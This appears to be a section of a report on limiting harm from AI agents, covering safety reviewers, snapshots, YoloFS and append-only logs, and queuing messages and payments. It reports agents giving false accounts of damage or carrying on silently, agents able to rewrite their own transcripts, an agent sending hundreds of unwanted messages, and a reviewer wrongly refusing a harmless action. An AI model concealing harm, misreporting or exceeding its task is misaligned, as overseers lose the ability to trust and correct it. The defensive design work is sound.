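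Li and colleagues showed in *Ring-0 by Default* that the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI block actions when the model behind them fails, after one to three minutes of retries. The reviewers refused only one harmless action in those tests, one of the 15 that reached Claude Code's reviewer. That reviewer called the action "irreversible local destruction", although it affected only a test file. One refusal in 15 is consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 30%. Both reviewers ran on gpt-6.1-sol in the tests, so other models may give different results.

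A false refusal does little harm if the agent can finish the task another way. Auto mode returns the reason for a refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Snapshots, transactions and independent logs

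When a reviewer misses a harmful action, the user may still be able to reverse it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could determine whether the damage was reversible, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved a permanent loss. Agents rarely alerted anyone to the harm. Where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

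Restoring a snapshot brings back deleted files but also discards any good work done after it was taken. A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. To do this, the system records each step and the information needed to undo it before carrying it out.

YoloFS applies both ideas to files:

1. The agent's changes go into a separate store, and the original files stay as they were. The agent sees the changed versions and can continue working.
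2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try again.
3. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and decides whether to apply them to the real files. The agent cannot make this decision.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the task, but the user still had to review them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer.

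Git offers less protection. It does not track files outside the repository or files the developer has set it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent can delete.

Deciding which actions to reverse requires a reliable record of what happened. Because some agents can rewrite their own transcripts, Li and colleagues call for an append-only log outside the agent. It would record every tool call and the input that led to it, so investigators could tell whether an action came from the user's request or from a document.

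Such a log would also help settle who is responsible. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), the researcher Kate Crawford discusses Yue's case and criticizes companies that blame the algorithm when something goes wrong. Crawford wants audits that trace an agent's actions from beginning to end. A log can support such audits but cannot prevent the harm.

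### Messages and payments

A rollback works only on data the system controls. Once the printer's mail server has accepted the reply, the printer has a copy, and restoring the owner's mailbox does not remove it. If the snapshot dates from before the reply, the agent will find the printer's question unanswered and may send a second reply. The rollback must therefore leave the record of sent messages intact.

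Payments are also hard to undo. The payer can restore their own account records to yesterday's state, but the money stays with the recipient. A refund is a new payment that depends on the recipient or a bank. A user can cancel a leaked password, but anyone who has read a leaked document still knows what it says. Li and colleagues consider rollback of effects that have left the sandbox an unsolved problem.

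According to Root.cz, OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to software engineer Chris Boyd, his wife and random contacts after he connected it to Apple's iMessage. A quota could have reduced the number, but the first unwanted message would still have gone out.

Delaying such actions is therefore safer than relying on correcting them later. The harness can hold messages and payments in a queue that the agent can add to but not release. The owner could then remove the firm's €12,000 limit from the reply before the printer receives it. Once the reply is sent, the owner can only send a correction, and the printer will negotiate knowing the limit.
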